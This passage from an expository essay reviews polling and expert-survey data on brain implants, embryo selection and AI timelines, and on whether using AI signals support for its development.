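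YouGov (2024) asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain. Overall, 20% said they would, compared with 11% in both the United States and Britain and 38% in India, where the sample was urban. The American figure is lower than Pew's, possibly because Pew's question mentioned a specific mental benefit.

People's willingness to use a device depends on its purpose even when it doesn't require surgery. Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, described wearable brain-computer interfaces to 1,142 Germans. People were more willing to use devices that restored a lost ability than devices that maintained or enhanced a normal one, and less willing to use devices for concentration than devices for sight or hand control. Companies that develop implants for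 patients are therefore working where public support is strongest and where insurers may pay.

### How early users put pressure on the rest

A minority who want an enhancement can change the choice for everyone else, especially when people compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose that embryo selection makes a child five-thirds as likely as an unselected child to get into a top college, as in the rise from 3% to 5%, and that colleges do not add places. If 90% of parents use it, a selected child's chance is only about 3.1%, because most competitors are also selected, and an unselected child's chance falls to about 1.9%. Almost nobody gains much, but couples who refuse put their child at a serious disadvantage. All the parents might prefer that nobody used embryo selection, yet each couple could still have good reason to buy it.

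Some benefits of intelligence don't work like this. A more capable doctor helps her patients even if they are no more intelligent themselves.

To test a simpler kind of pressure, Meyer and colleagues told some people that 10% of prospective parents used embryo selection and others that 90% did. On average, the second group rated their own likelihood of using it 5 points higher. That is a small response to such a large difference, so other people's example alone would not turn a small group of users into a majority. But the experiment did not test how parents respond when their own child has to compete with classmates who were selected as embryos. Pew found that 60% of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread.

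Early users can also change public opinion. Meyer and colleagues report that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 Harris poll. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby, more than 60% supported it and would consider using it. A survey taken before a technology exists may therefore be a poor guide to how people will respond to its first success.

### What experts expect

Experts' forecasts of AI depend heavily on wording too. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, that date had been 2060. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date in the 2023 survey was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so neither date deserves much confidence.

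These researchers disagreed with the public about how fast AI should progress. About 35% wanted progress to be slower than it was at the time, and 38% wanted it to be faster. AI experts were also more hopeful than the public in a Pew study published in 2025. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would resemble the fastest of three scenarios, in which AI reduces years of research to days or weeks. Some forecasts have already proved too cautious, as Greenblatt's forecast of the speedup at Anthropic did.

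The earlier estimates for other routes are a betting price for brain emulation and the judgments of two people with a stake in genetic selection. Neither is a survey of specialists, so they cannot show how experts as a group would rank AI, biological augmentation and emulation.

Expectations can also affect what happens. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, but a majority expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway. People who think an outcome is inevitable have less reason to campaign against it. Developers who expect their rivals to continue may see no point in pausing, as in the race game.

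### From opinions to votes

An opinion about AI affects policy only if people act on it. The questions in these polls were mostly about AI alone, so the results don't show how many people would change their vote over it. A voter who wants AI slowed down may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without planning to vote on it themselves.

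Voters also need a candidate who offers what they want. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Data centers were already a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 elections. People who live near a proposed data center can press local officials to refuse it, but they have no comparable local vote on training a model.

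### Whether using AI is a vote for it

More than a billion people use AI, and one could argue that their behavior is better evidence of what they want than their answers to pollsters. Subscribers spend money on their choice, which poll respondents don't have to do. AI companies also respond to customers, so if people had preferred narrow tools to general assistants, investors would have had less reason to fund increasingly general models.

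But people can use AI and sensibly want it to develop more slowly. A person who cancels a $20 monthly subscription takes $240 a year from a company, which is about one part in 270 million if the company's annual revenue is $65 billion. She loses all the benefit of the product and has almost no effect on how fast AI develops. A law to slow AI would slow her competitors as well, so she might vote for it and keep her subscription until it passed.

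Many people use AI and worry about it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of American adults had used AI to research topics that interested them, and that more were concerned than excited about it. Gallup (2026) notes that young adults have become more negative about AI despite using it, and that only 27% of Americans trust businesses some or a lot to use it responsibly.

Buyers also have very unequal influence. Someone who uses a free chatbot contributes no subscription revenue, while a company can spend millions on software that its employees did not choose. Investors are paying for products that customers have not yet seen. Customers can choose among the models on sale, but a company cannot tell from their purchases whether they want it to spend the money on building a superintelligence.
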